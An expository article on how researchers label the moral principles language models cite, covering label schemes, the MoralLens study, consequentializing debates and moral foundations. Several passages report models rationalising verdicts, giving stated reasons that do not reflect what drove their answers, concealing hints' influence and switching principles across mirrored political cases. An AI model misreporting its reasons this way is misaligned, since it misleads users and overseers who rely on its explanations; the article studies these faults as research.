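# Coding and classifying the principles language models cite in moral justifications

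## What it means for two justifications to cite the same principle

Coding a moral justification means labeling it with the principle it appeals to. Social scientists have long coded interviews and newspaper articles, and researchers now do the same with the output of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They want to know which considerations a model appeals to when it defends a moral verdict, and whether these stay the same when only an irrelevant detail of the case changes. Here, a justification is the text in which a model gives its reasons for a verdict, before or after stating it. A principle is a general consideration that the model offers as a reason, such as "keep promises" or "save the most lives".

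Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a university should cancel a controversial talk, and varies the party to which the speaker belongs. Over several runs the model produces three answers:

- A: "It should go ahead, because open debate helps people find out what is true."
- B: "It should be cancelled, because inflammatory speech gets people hurt."
- C: "It should go ahead, because students have a right to hear the speaker they invited."

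Which of these justifications share a principle depends on how the reader sorts reasons. A and C reach the same verdict, but they could do so for different reasons. A reader who sorts by whether a reason concerns the talk's effects will put A with B, since A cites knowledge gained and B cites injuries. C cites no effects, and the students would have their right even if the talk taught nobody anything. A reader who sorts by political value may instead put A and C under free expression and B under protection from harm. A reader who sorts by the particular good at stake will separate all three.

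We can't tell from the texts whether they cite the same principle, because none of them states its principle in full. A gives a fact about open debate, and the reader has to supply the principle that makes this fact a reason. That principle could be "allow whatever helps people find the truth", "protect open debate" or "do what has the best results". All three lead to the same verdict on this talk but to different verdicts in other cases, such as one involving a speaker with a long record of fabrication. C could likewise rest on respect for rights in general or on the narrower idea that students should run their own events.

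Whether two justifications cite the same principle depends on the label scheme, the fixed set of categories to which a researcher assigns principles, and especially on how finely it divides them. Any two justifications match if the label is as broad as "do what is morally best", while almost none match if the labels follow the exact wording. Useful schemes fall somewhere between, and a researcher has to choose a level of detail and defend it before a count of matches means anything.

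### Why researchers look for a change of principle

*The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which 88 Californian students read about someone throwing a large man into the path of a trolley to save a hundred others. For half the students, the man was Tyrone Payton and the hundred belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the hundred belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested that Tyrone was Black and Chip was white. The students then rated the act and several general statements, including that we should never violate core principles such as not killing innocent people. Liberal students were more willing to endorse sacrificing one person for many when the victim was Chip, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. When the researchers asked about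 civilian deaths in the Iraq war instead, conservatives accepted the deaths of Iraqis more readily than those of Americans.

A general principle covers both versions of the story. If people rely on it in one version but not in the other, and the versions differ only in something they themselves consider irrelevant, then the principle probably did not determine their verdict. More likely, they wanted a certain verdict and found a principle to fit it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

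That inference works only if the person judging considers the feature irrelevant. Uhlmann and colleagues checked this with 238 students, of whom 87% said that a victim's race should not count. Only 38% said the same of age, so age would have been a poor choice. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, which they call naïve particularism. On this explanation, people may believe that no principle holds across all situations, and so see nothing wrong with using different rules for Chip and Tyrone. The researchers gave 38 students both versions, one after the other. Particularists should have been willing to answer the two differently, but the students repeated their first answer almost exactly (the correlation was 0.98), and all of them wrote that race should play no part.

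Researchers have applied the same design to language models. They build mirrored cases, which differ only in something that should not matter morally, such as which political side is affected. They then look for a principle switch, where the model cites different principles in the two cases. The students rated statements that the psychologists had written, so nobody had to work out which principle a text contained. A model writes its own reasons, so the researcher now has to work this out, which raises the problem of A, B and C.

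Justifications have to be compared across cases because each answer may look fine alone. A model might reasonably cite principle A to defend one party's speaker, and reasonably cite principle B to turn away the other party's. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about political bias generally. In one of its examples, a model asked to criticise Christianity produced a long catalogue of harms, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. The paper therefore uses a language-model judge, a model that assesses another model's text, to read both answers of a pair together. This judge scores rhetoric and framing, though, so it could miss a change of principle between two answers with the same tone.

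A study of factual questions shows how far inconsistent reasons can support an inference of rationalisation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of reversed questions in separate conversations. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. Asked the reverse, it again answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share with a systematic contradiction of this general kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and so change its answer. They still favour rationalisation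 as the explanation, partly because they found traces of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

The evidence is weaker for moral cases. A and B do not contradict each other the way two "no" answers about the river and the salt flat do, because a person can believe both that open debate uncovers truth and that inflammatory speech gets people hurt. A party's name may also suggest different background facts, such as disorder at earlier talks, so that the cases no longer quite mirror each other.

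### Verdict, justification, principle and ethical theory

We can learn little about a principle from the verdict alone, the conclusion that the talk should go ahead or not, as Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) show in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for some of these, pick the relevant principles from a fixed list that included harm, veracity and justice. The three strongest models matched the human annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89% of the cases. On everyday moral cases, however, a model's and a person's choices of principle overlapped by only 0.35, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Two people's choices overlapped by only 0.42, so most of the disagreement is not peculiar to models, although the paper presents it as a divergence between people and models.

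An ethical theory sits a level above principles. It is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, and so of why a given principle should count. Four theories, or families of theories, matter for what follows:

- Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, tells us to bring about the greatest overall well-being.
- Deontology holds that there are duties and constraints which do not depend on outcomes, so that some acts, such as lying or killing the innocent, are wrong in themselves. Many deontologists still give consequences some weight.
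- Virtue ethics starts from character and asks what an honest, brave or generous person would do.
- Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.

Different moral theories can share a principle. A deontologist may treat "keep promises" as a duty, and a consequentialist may accept the same rule because people fare better when they follow it. Philosophers also disagree about some of the boundaries between theories, which matters a good deal when theories serve as labels.

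Theories of this kind also differ from theories in moral psychology, which describe how people judge rather than what is right. Coders draw labels from both. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology. Of these, 49 built on moral foundations theory, a psychological account, while only 26 mentioned any of the main ethical theories. Two thirds of the papers did not define the moral terms they used. A label such as "fairness" may therefore cover quite different texts in different papers.

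### The coding procedure

The steps are much the same whatever the labels. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it includes nearly all of them.

The models justified their decisions in 640 variants of one dilemma, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The variants differed in the age, gender, fitness, social status and number of the people in the car's path. Each standard model answered each case five times, because a model's reasons can differ from run to run. Half of the design asked for the reasoning before the decision, and the other half reversed the order.

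Samway and colleagues next drew up a label scheme. They read about 100 responses, identified 16 categories, such as "Max Number of Lives" and "Save the Vulnerable", and filed each one under consequentialism or deontology. Such a list needs written instructions that define each label and tell the coder how many labels one text may receive. Good instructions also cover texts that fit no label. Samway and colleagues allowed one or more labels per text.

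A coder, either a person or a language-model judge, then applies the scheme. This study used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A researcher can also ask the model that wrote the justification to label it, which produces a self-label.

Labels should be checked for reliability and validity before anyone uses them. Reliability is the extent to which different coders, or repeated runs of one coder, label the same texts alike. Validity is the extent to which the labels capture the principle the text invokes, and coders can agree perfectly on the wrong label. Samway and colleagues compared the judge's labels with their own hand annotations of a sample of responses. The judge's precision was 0.845, meaning that about 85% of the labels it assigned were also in the human annotation, and its recall was 0.859, meaning that it found about 86% of the human labels. The sample came from two models and included only answers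 in which the model reasoned before deciding, so it offers less assurance about reasons given afterwards, which make up the other half of the study's main comparison.

What remains is to combine the labels and compare cases. The study's index is the share of consequentialist labels minus the share of deontological ones:

index = (consequentialist labels − deontological labels) / all labels

The score runs from −1 to +1, with higher values meaning a larger share of consequentialist reasons. It averaged 0.052 when models reasoned first and 0.230 when they decided first. Since every label belongs to one theory or the other, the share of consequentialist reasons rose from about 53% to about 62%. Yet models that decided first saved the larger group less often. Anyone comparing mirrored cases should at least keep the order of reasons and verdict fixed, since a change in order may produce the difference.

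An index like this can also miss a model's switch between justifications. If a model always gave justification A for one party's speakers and justification B for the other's, and the coder classified both as consequentialist, the index would be +1 for each party.

### Stated reasons and causes

A label describes the reason a model gave for its verdict. There is a good deal of evidence that the stated reason may not be what led the model to that verdict.

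Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in 4 runs out of 30. The show's fame had not changed, so it cannot explain the drop. A coder who labelled the original reason "popularity" would have read the text correctly but would not have learned that list position affected the choice.

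In other tests, a researcher deliberately adds a hint such as "the answer is C" and checks whether a model that adopts C acknowledges the hint's influence. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of this work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the review reports a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

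Models also make the opposite error of citing influences that were not there. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines how models explained themselves after changing their answers under pressure. Most of the 3,578 justifications gave reasons about the content of the question, but some appealed to other people or to a consensus that the prompt had not mentioned. This exploratory analysis used a language-model judge to sort the justifications, and the judge was checked against a human coder.

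Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three open models multiple-choice questions with hints. They trained probes, small statistical predictors that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict this about as well as another language model could after reading the whole text. The questions covered general knowledge, science and algebra, so the result applies to moral verdicts only by analogy.

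The evidence is thinner for moral dilemmas themselves. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models using Kohlberg's stages, a psychological scale that runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. In most models, reasons and choices matched. A few argued from universal principles while choosing actions that the researchers associated with lower stages, a pattern they call moral decoupling. I would not give these exceptions much weight, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasoning, and people at the same stage can defend opposite actions.

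Machidon and colleagues use the term "expressed moral grounds" for what coders can study, meaning reasons that people can inspect and dispute, regardless of what produced the verdict.

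## Labels taken from ethical theories

Ethical theories are an obvious source of labels for a model's principles because they have names and textbook definitions. Two of them, consequentialism and deontology, also seem to divide the field neatly in two, and researchers still rely on this pair. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), for example, examines whether models apply an ethical stance coherently when the wording of a dilemma varies, and the main stances it describes are deontology and utilitarianism.

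But models often justify a verdict without naming a theory. They write that the boys have more years ahead of them, or that a homeless man's life counts as much as an executive's, and a researcher has to decide which theory each reason belongs to. Samway and colleagues published all of their decisions, so we can examine each one.

### The MoralLens scheme

Samway and colleagues call their scheme MoralLens and its labels rationales. The scheme has eight rationales for each theory and an "Other" category for texts that fit none of them. They applied it to 425,600 responses from 85 models. The responses averaged about 136 words. For each one, the judge received the model's reasoning and the list of rationales, with instructions to name every rationale present, starting with the most relevant. It assigned an average of 1.72 labels per response, and the index gives more weight to those it named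 first.

The overall averages of the index (consequentialist share minus deontological share) conceal large differences between kinds of case:

| Feature that varied | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| All cases | 0.052 | 0.230 |

The index was higher in all four rows when models decided first, so the shift is not limited to one kind of case. But the kind of case mattered more than the order. When models gave reasons first, the index differed by 0.507 between the age and gender cases, while the two orders differed by 0.178 overall. A study with more age cases would have rated the models as more consequentialist.

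Models' reasoning before a decision was more deontological than the explanations they gave afterwards. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that this reasoning favoured deontology, which was not true on average. Negative values of the index indicate deontology, but the average was 0.052, slightly above zero, and the index was negative only for gender and social status.

Two differences between the halves of the study complicate even this comparison. When the researchers asked for the decision first, models still overwhelmingly began with the part headed "Scratchpad", so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in that half. The models also made different decisions in the two halves. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they averaged 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first. Choosing one doctor over five criminals requires a different defense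 from choosing the five, so part of the change in reasons may follow from the change in decisions.

Other comparisons produced shifts of similar size. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason at length with their closest ordinary counterparts. The reasoning model had a higher index in five pairs, by 0.03 to 0.34, and a lower one in the sixth, by 0.05. They also compared four models before and after training on human preferences. The three larger models became more deontological, by 0.05 to 0.15, and the smallest became more consequentialist.

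The researchers did not send refusals to the judge. If a model declined to choose or broke the required format, they asked again, up to ten times in all. They attributed many of these failures to formatting, but a refusal to rank one life above another can be a moral position, and the index omits it.

### Checking the judge against people

The study summarises the judge's accuracy with a score called F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

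F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose the judge labels a response "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", while a person labels it only "Egalitarianism". Half of the judge's labels are right, so precision is 0.5. The judge found the person's only label, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

A graduate student in machine learning coded 64 responses, and the judge had a precision of 0.849, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 of 0.819 against these labels. Calculating F1 directly from that precision and recall gives 0.85, so the researchers presumably calculated it for each response and then averaged, which tends to give a lower number. A second student coded eight of the same responses, on which the judge's F1 was 0.833. The two students' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.808.

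These scores are respectable, but the sample is very small. At 1.72 labels per response, 64 responses contain about 110 labels, an average of seven for each rationale, and the rarer rationales may have come up once or not at all. The students had only eight responses in common, so one more disagreement between them could have changed their kappa considerably.

F1 also treats all mistakes alike, even those that don't affect the index. If the judge writes "Pick Randomly" where a person wrote "Egalitarianism", the index stays the same because both labels count as deontological, whereas writing "Max Hope" for "Save the Vulnerable" moves the label from one theory to the other. The students checked only whether the judge had picked the right rationale, not whether Samway and colleagues had filed that rationale under the right theory, which is a philosophical question.

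### Sixteen rationales under two theories

The table gives the rationales with shortened definitions. The last column suggests how someone might read the same reason under a different heading.

| Filed under | Rationale | Instruction | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Max Number of Lives | Save the most lives | Many deontologists agree if no duty forbids it |
| | Max Life Length | Save whoever should live longer | Fairness to those who have had less of life |
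| | Max Future Contribution | Save whoever could contribute most to society | None obvious |
| | Max Dependents | Save whoever has more dependents | A duty to the dependents |
| | Max Inspiration | Save whoever's survival would inspire most | None obvious |
| | Save the Strong | Save the stronger, who is likelier to survive | None obvious |
| | Max Hope | Save the weaker, so that all may survive | Protection of the vulnerable |
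| | Max Past Contribution | Save whoever has contributed more | Desert |
| Deontology | Egalitarianism | Treat all individuals as morally equal | Utilitarians also count everyone equally |
| | Pick Randomly | Choose at random | Indifference between equally good outcomes |
| | Save the Vulnerable | Save the more vulnerable | Harm to the worse off is a worse outcome |
| | Save the Underprivileged | Save the disadvantaged | Harm to the worse off is a worse outcome |
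| | Retributive Justice | Save the innocent over serious wrongdoers | Deterrence |
| | Appeal to Law | Follow existing law | Good effects of obeying the law |
| | Animal Rights | Give weight to animals' well-being | Utilitarian concern for all sentient beings |
| | Favor Humans | Save humans over animals | Humans have more well-being to lose |

"Max Past Contribution" is the clearest misfit among the consequentialist labels. What someone has already done for society stays the same whoever dies, so saving them for that reason rewards them without improving the outcome. This is an appeal to desert, the idea that people should get what their conduct has earned. "Retributive Justice" also appeals to desert, for wrongdoing rather than service, but it counts as deontological. If a model spares a retired surgeon for her years of work and a bystander for his innocence, its two reasons therefore receive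 opposite labels even though they have the same form. A consequentialist could answer that rewarding service encourages more of it, but the definition doesn't mention any future benefit.

"Max Hope" and "Save the Vulnerable" both describe favouring the weaker person, but under "Max Hope" the purpose is to give everyone a better chance of surviving, while "Save the Vulnerable" has no further aim. If a model writes only "save the elderly woman, because she is frail", the coder can't tell which label applies, because the response doesn't state its purpose. The judge also had trouble with these labels. In one published example, a model resolved to save whoever had the highest chance of living and chose a pregnant woman, but the response was labelled "Max Hope", which is defined as favouring the weaker person.

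Classifying "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly" as deontological may matter more for the results. Utilitarianism gives everyone's well-being equal weight, so when two groups are the same size and nothing else separates them, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either and can choose at random. One published response has only these two labels, even though the model adopted what it called a utilitarian perspective. Asked to choose between two criminals and two women, it noted that the numbers were equal and concluded that the choice was essentially random.

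This casts some doubt on one of the study's most consistent findings, that every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size. Some of that pattern may come from counting a utilitarian tie as deontology. Samway and colleagues also found that models that cited "Egalitarianism" more often tended to save the larger group more often, as we would expect if some of those citations meant that each life counts for one.

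A single doubtful rationale can change the sign of the index. Suppose a model's responses yield 100 equally weighted labels:

- 30 for "Max Number of Lives"
- 15 for "Max Future Contribution"
- 10 for "Max Past Contribution"
- 25 for "Egalitarianism"
- 20 for "Save the Vulnerable"

The index is (55 − 45) / 100 = 0.10 under the published grouping. If we group "Max Past Contribution" under deontology instead, the index becomes (45 − 55) / 100 = −0.10, so the model now leans toward deontology even though the texts and the 16-way labels are the same.

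Moving a rationale that makes up a share *s* of the labels from consequentialism to deontology lowers the index by 2*s*. The study's figure of 0.052 for reasons given first would therefore drop to zero if 2.6% of the labels moved. The gap of 0.178 between the two orders is less sensitive to relabeling. It would close only if the relabeled rationales were 8.9 percentage points more common among reasons given after the decision than among those given before it.

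Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either consequentialism or deontology, or to a theory they did not study. They add that what they call consequentialism is often only act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Rule utilitarianism judges an act by whether it conforms to rules that would maximise well-being if people followed them. A rule utilitarian can therefore cite the rule alone, and most coders would call that rationale deontological. Coders could easily make the same mistake with the definition in *Incoherent by Design?*, which describes deontology as evaluating acts by well-established rules.

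### Reasons the model mentions and reasons it acts on

A model may also raise a reason and then drop it. In another published example, a model had to choose between an elderly woman and an elderly man. It considered future contributions and dependents, had too little information about either, and chose the woman because society has tended to put women first. The judge labeled this response "Max Future Contribution" and "Max Dependents". Its instructions required only that the reasons be present in the text, and both are, but neither supports the decision.

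*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives its judge a more demanding task. For each rationale on a fixed list, the judge records whether the model did not mention it, only mentioned it, or mentioned it and acted on it. The judge then picks the rationale that most influenced the stated decision. Under these rules, a coder could record the dependents as mentioned but not acted on, and leave them out of the count.

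Counting words makes the problem worse. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) assigns theories to a model's reasoning by searching for cue words, then checks the result against the model's self-label. "Utilitarian", "outcome" and "minimize harm" count towards utilitarianism, while "duty", "dignity" and "regardless of consequences" count towards deontology. The paper acknowledges that reasoning that names utilitarianism once but is deontological throughout will be labelled utilitarian. "Lying is wrong whatever the outcome" would also count towards utilitarianism, because it contains "outcome". The response about the two criminals and the two women contains "utilitarian" and none of the deontological cues, so a word count would reverse the label that MoralLens gave it.

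Word counts also miss moral reasoning written in plain language. This is the main reason the comparison could use only 25 of 286 reasoning texts from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Restating duties as outcomes

Better definitions and instructions would fix some of these errors. A harder problem is consequentializing, which means restating a duty as an outcome to promote. Several philosophers argue that we can do this with almost any duty.

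*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the restated version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that badness outweighs any amount of other good. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* applies the idea to a ban on lying, which becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

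The words "her own" let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* article shows why this matters with a case in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his. On the common-sense view, he should keep it. But if broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. To recover the duty, the consequentializer says that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

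Dreier and another philosopher, Douglas Portmore, defend this strategy for different purposes. Dreier holds that a duty-based theory and its consequentialist restatement are the same view in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The distinction between consequentialism and its rivals would then be unimportant. Portmore thinks the distinction matters and that consequentialism is more attractive than its rivals. He wants to keep the idea that acts are right or wrong because of our reasons to prefer their outcomes, while avoiding utilitarianism's least acceptable implications, such as that it is permissible to kill an innocent person for a slightly better result.

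If Dreier is right, a two-way label may record little more than a model's choice of notation. Consider three justifications for keeping a promise:

- D: "She should keep it, because she gave her word."
- E: "She should keep it, because a broken promise is a bad thing to bring about."
- F: "She should keep it, because nobody will trust her again if she doesn't."

A coder who looks for talk of outcomes will group E with F, while one who asks whether the promise matters in itself or only for its further effects will group D with E. Suppose a model always writes D about one party's senator and E about the other's. The first coder gets an index of −1 for one party and +1 for the other, the largest difference possible, while the second gets −1 for both. The label scheme therefore determines whether the model appears to switch principles, and whether it really does depends on a dispute that philosophers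 have not settled.

Brown replies that consequentializing has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. He then proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, and finds familiar theories that violate each of them:

- *Agent neutrality.* Which of a set of outcomes it is right to choose cannot depend on who is choosing. Abe's duty violates this condition, because Abe should choose the outcome in which he keeps his promise while Bert should choose the one in which Bert keeps his.
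- *No moral dilemmas.* At least one option must always be right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can leave a person with no permissible option, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top.
- *Dominance.* If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one can never become right while the right one is still available.

Dominance is the least intuitive of these, and Brown illustrates it with a theory in which an option is right if it is good enough, meaning that it produces at least 80% of the well-being of the best alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and both 100 and 80 are right. No single ranking gives both results, since 80 would have to rank below 100 in one case and equal to it in the other.

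Consequentializers can answer some of this. Those who let the ranking vary from person to person can accommodate Abe, although Brown objects that each person then has a different thing to maximise. Dreier finds theories that allow dilemmas implausible anyway. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broadly we can interpret "maximise the good" before the phrase becomes meaningless.

Brown's argument concerns only verdicts, and he sets aside the question of why an act is right. That question matters more for coding, because a justification is an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one objection about explanation to W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt, who held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. Consequentializers hold instead that breaking promises is wrong because broken promises are bad. On Ross's view, D and E cite different grounds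 even if they never lead to different verdicts, although we can seldom tell from a model's two sentences which ground it treats as basic.

Abe's case suggests a better test than vocabulary. If a model refuses to break one promise even to prevent two equally serious breaches by others, a ranking that everybody shares cannot easily support that refusal, whatever words the model uses. Most textbooks would call such a refusal deontological. MoralLens contains no rationale of this kind. None of its eight deontological rationales is a constraint on killing, lying or breaking promises. In its cases the car will kill one group or the other, so a model never has to decide whether to do wrong to prevent a greater wrong.

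Some philosophers deny that the labels "deontological" and "consequentialist" exclude each other. *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, defines act-consequentialism by its structure, as a theory that ranks the worlds agents could bring about and requires them to bring about the highest-ranked one. A theory with that structure can still contain duties. An index that assigns every rationale to exactly one theory excludes this possibility.

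### Impartial concern and willingness to harm

The label "utilitarian" can also group together attitudes that people hold separately. For years psychologists applied it to anyone who would sacrifice one person to save several, as in the trolley problem. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, asked whether such people care more about the greater good in general. Among 194 American participants, those who gave more "utilitarian" answers scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). Both findings fit poorly with utilitarianism, which requires equal concern for everyone.

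*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two unusual demands that utilitarianism makes. The first, impartial beneficence, is to give everyone's well-being the same weight, including that of distant strangers. The second, instrumental harm, is to be willing to harm innocent people for a better overall result, even when a moral rule would forbid it. A utilitarian accepts both demands, but other people may accept only one or neither.

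To test this, the researchers collected 94 statements, revised them with the help of 11 moral philosophers and gave the remaining 77 to 960 people. They kept nine after a statistical analysis of the answers. Five measure impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. Four measure instrumental harm, such as the claim that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. In a new sample of 282 people, scores on the two parts correlated at only 0.14. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm.

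Among 81 people working or studying in moral philosophy, the correlation was 0.75. The researchers deliberately recruited from institutions that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it, which probably raised the figure. Even so, it makes sense that people who know the theory would accept or reject its parts together.

Researchers still dispute what sacrificial judgments mean. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, defend the older interpretation, partly with evidence from philosophers. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, philosophers who identify as consequentialists endorse sacrificial harm more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists do. Lay people may endorse it for different reasons, however. In the 2017 data, Kahane and colleagues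 found a weak correlation (0.21) between impartial beneficence and approval of the sacrifice, but *Beyond Trolleyology*, a later review, reports no reliable link between impartial beneficence and dilemma answers.

The label "consequentialist" can cover two different principles: impartial concern for everyone, and willingness to harm some people to save more. Suppose a model defends foreign aid because strangers abroad matter as much as neighbours, and defends torture because it would save more people than it harms. A coder would give both reasons the same label, so the index would not register a switch from one to the other. *Incoherent by Design?* associates utilitarianism with "cold reasoning", which, given the findings on empathy, fits willingness to harm better than it fits impartial concern.

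*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the two-part scale's nine statements for language models and adds new ones, making the set ten times as large. It measures how much a model agrees with given statements, not which principle the model cites unprompted. A coder could still replace "consequentialist" with two labels, one for each part of the scale, at least for cases in which somebody may do harm to help others.

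### Uses of a two-way label

Despite these faults, the two-way label still picks up whether a model's justifications are mainly about results. When one group was larger than the other, the number of lives became relevant and the index rose in every model, as it should if the labels respond to content. The label is also easy to compare across models and conditions if the scheme, the judge and the mix of cases stay the same. It works better for measuring differences between conditions than for deciding what kind of moral reasoner a model is.

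The index works best as a summary of finer labels that the researcher has kept. Anyone with the 16 rationales can recalculate it with "Max Past Contribution" counted under the other theory, or with "Egalitarianism" left out, and report the range. A model that scores 0.10 under one classification and −0.10 under another has no clear leaning. If a model's index falls from 0.6 in one mirrored case to −0.6 in the other, and the disputed rationale never exceeds a tenth of the labels, reclassifying that rationale can shrink the gap of 1.2 by no more than 0.2. The researcher should then read the texts to check whether the model has only gone from writing like E to writing like D.

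## Labels taken from moral foundations, lists of duties and the texts themselves

Researchers who want more than two labels can borrow a list from moral psychology or from philosophers who recognise several duties, or they can build one from the models' answers. These lists differ in length and in what a label stands for, which is not always a principle. A label may stand for something people care about or a feature of an act that counts for or against it, or it may just be a phrase that a coder thought summed up the text.

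### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory tries to explain why cultures disagree about morality yet keep returning to the same themes. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, after reviewing work in anthropology and psychology. They argued that cultures build their moralities on the same few intuitive concerns, which they called foundations. The first version had five, each with a virtue pole and a vice pole:

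| Virtue | Vice | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Avoiding physical and emotional damage to others |
| Fairness | Cheating | Justice, rights and unfair treatment |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
| Authority | Subversion | Deferring to legitimate authority and defending tradition |
| Purity | Degradation | Avoiding contamination of body or spirit |

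Most of these definitions come from Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They describe each foundation as a set of intuitions and measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how well various statements describe them, which is a different use of the theory from sorting texts.

The most common way to find moral foundations in a text is to count words. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for each foundation, and a program counts how many of them appear in the text. Of the 92 papers that Vida and colleagues surveyed, 35 used the original list, and several other datasets extend it. The method takes little effort and always gives the same result for the same text, but like the search for cue words of ethical theories, it ignores how a word is used. For example, it could count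 "equal" towards fairness in "Equal shares would be unjust", although the writer rejects equal shares.

### Concerns and principles

A foundation is broader than a principle, and some datasets record the two separately. In an example from *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. The foundation is fairness, and the principle, which the datasets call a rule of thumb, is that if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for the repairs. In another pair of examples, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed both fall under authority, though it is hard to think of a useful principle that applies to both.

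Liu and colleagues think this variety explains why classifiers struggle with foundations. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the foundation of short moral texts. Its accuracy approached 100% on rules of thumb from the training set but was much lower on new ones. They then reduced the task to two classes and raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Performance did not improve on one dataset and barely improved on the other, whereas the same model kept improving at telling positive from negative film reviews. Current models are far stronger than BERT, but a better classifier would still label both the birthday party and the weed "authority".

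Fairness causes the most trouble when researchers compare justifications. Suppose two volunteers for a political party share a bonus of $400, one having worked 30 hours and the other 10. A model might defend either of two divisions:

- G: "Pay them by the hour, because people should get what they have earned."
- H: "Split it evenly, because both gave up their time for the same cause."

G gives the volunteers $300 and $100, while H gives them $200 each. G's principle is "reward merit" and H's is "share equally", but a coder who uses the five foundations will label both "fairness". If the model wrote G about one party's volunteers and H about the other's, the labels would not show the difference.

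Detailed coding instructions don't necessarily help. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) lists facts that indicate a violation of a moral foundation. Under fairness, it lists cheating, free riding and reducing equality. By those criteria, both ways of dividing the bonus arguably violate fairness, because an even split lets the second volunteer free ride and paying by the hour reduces equality.

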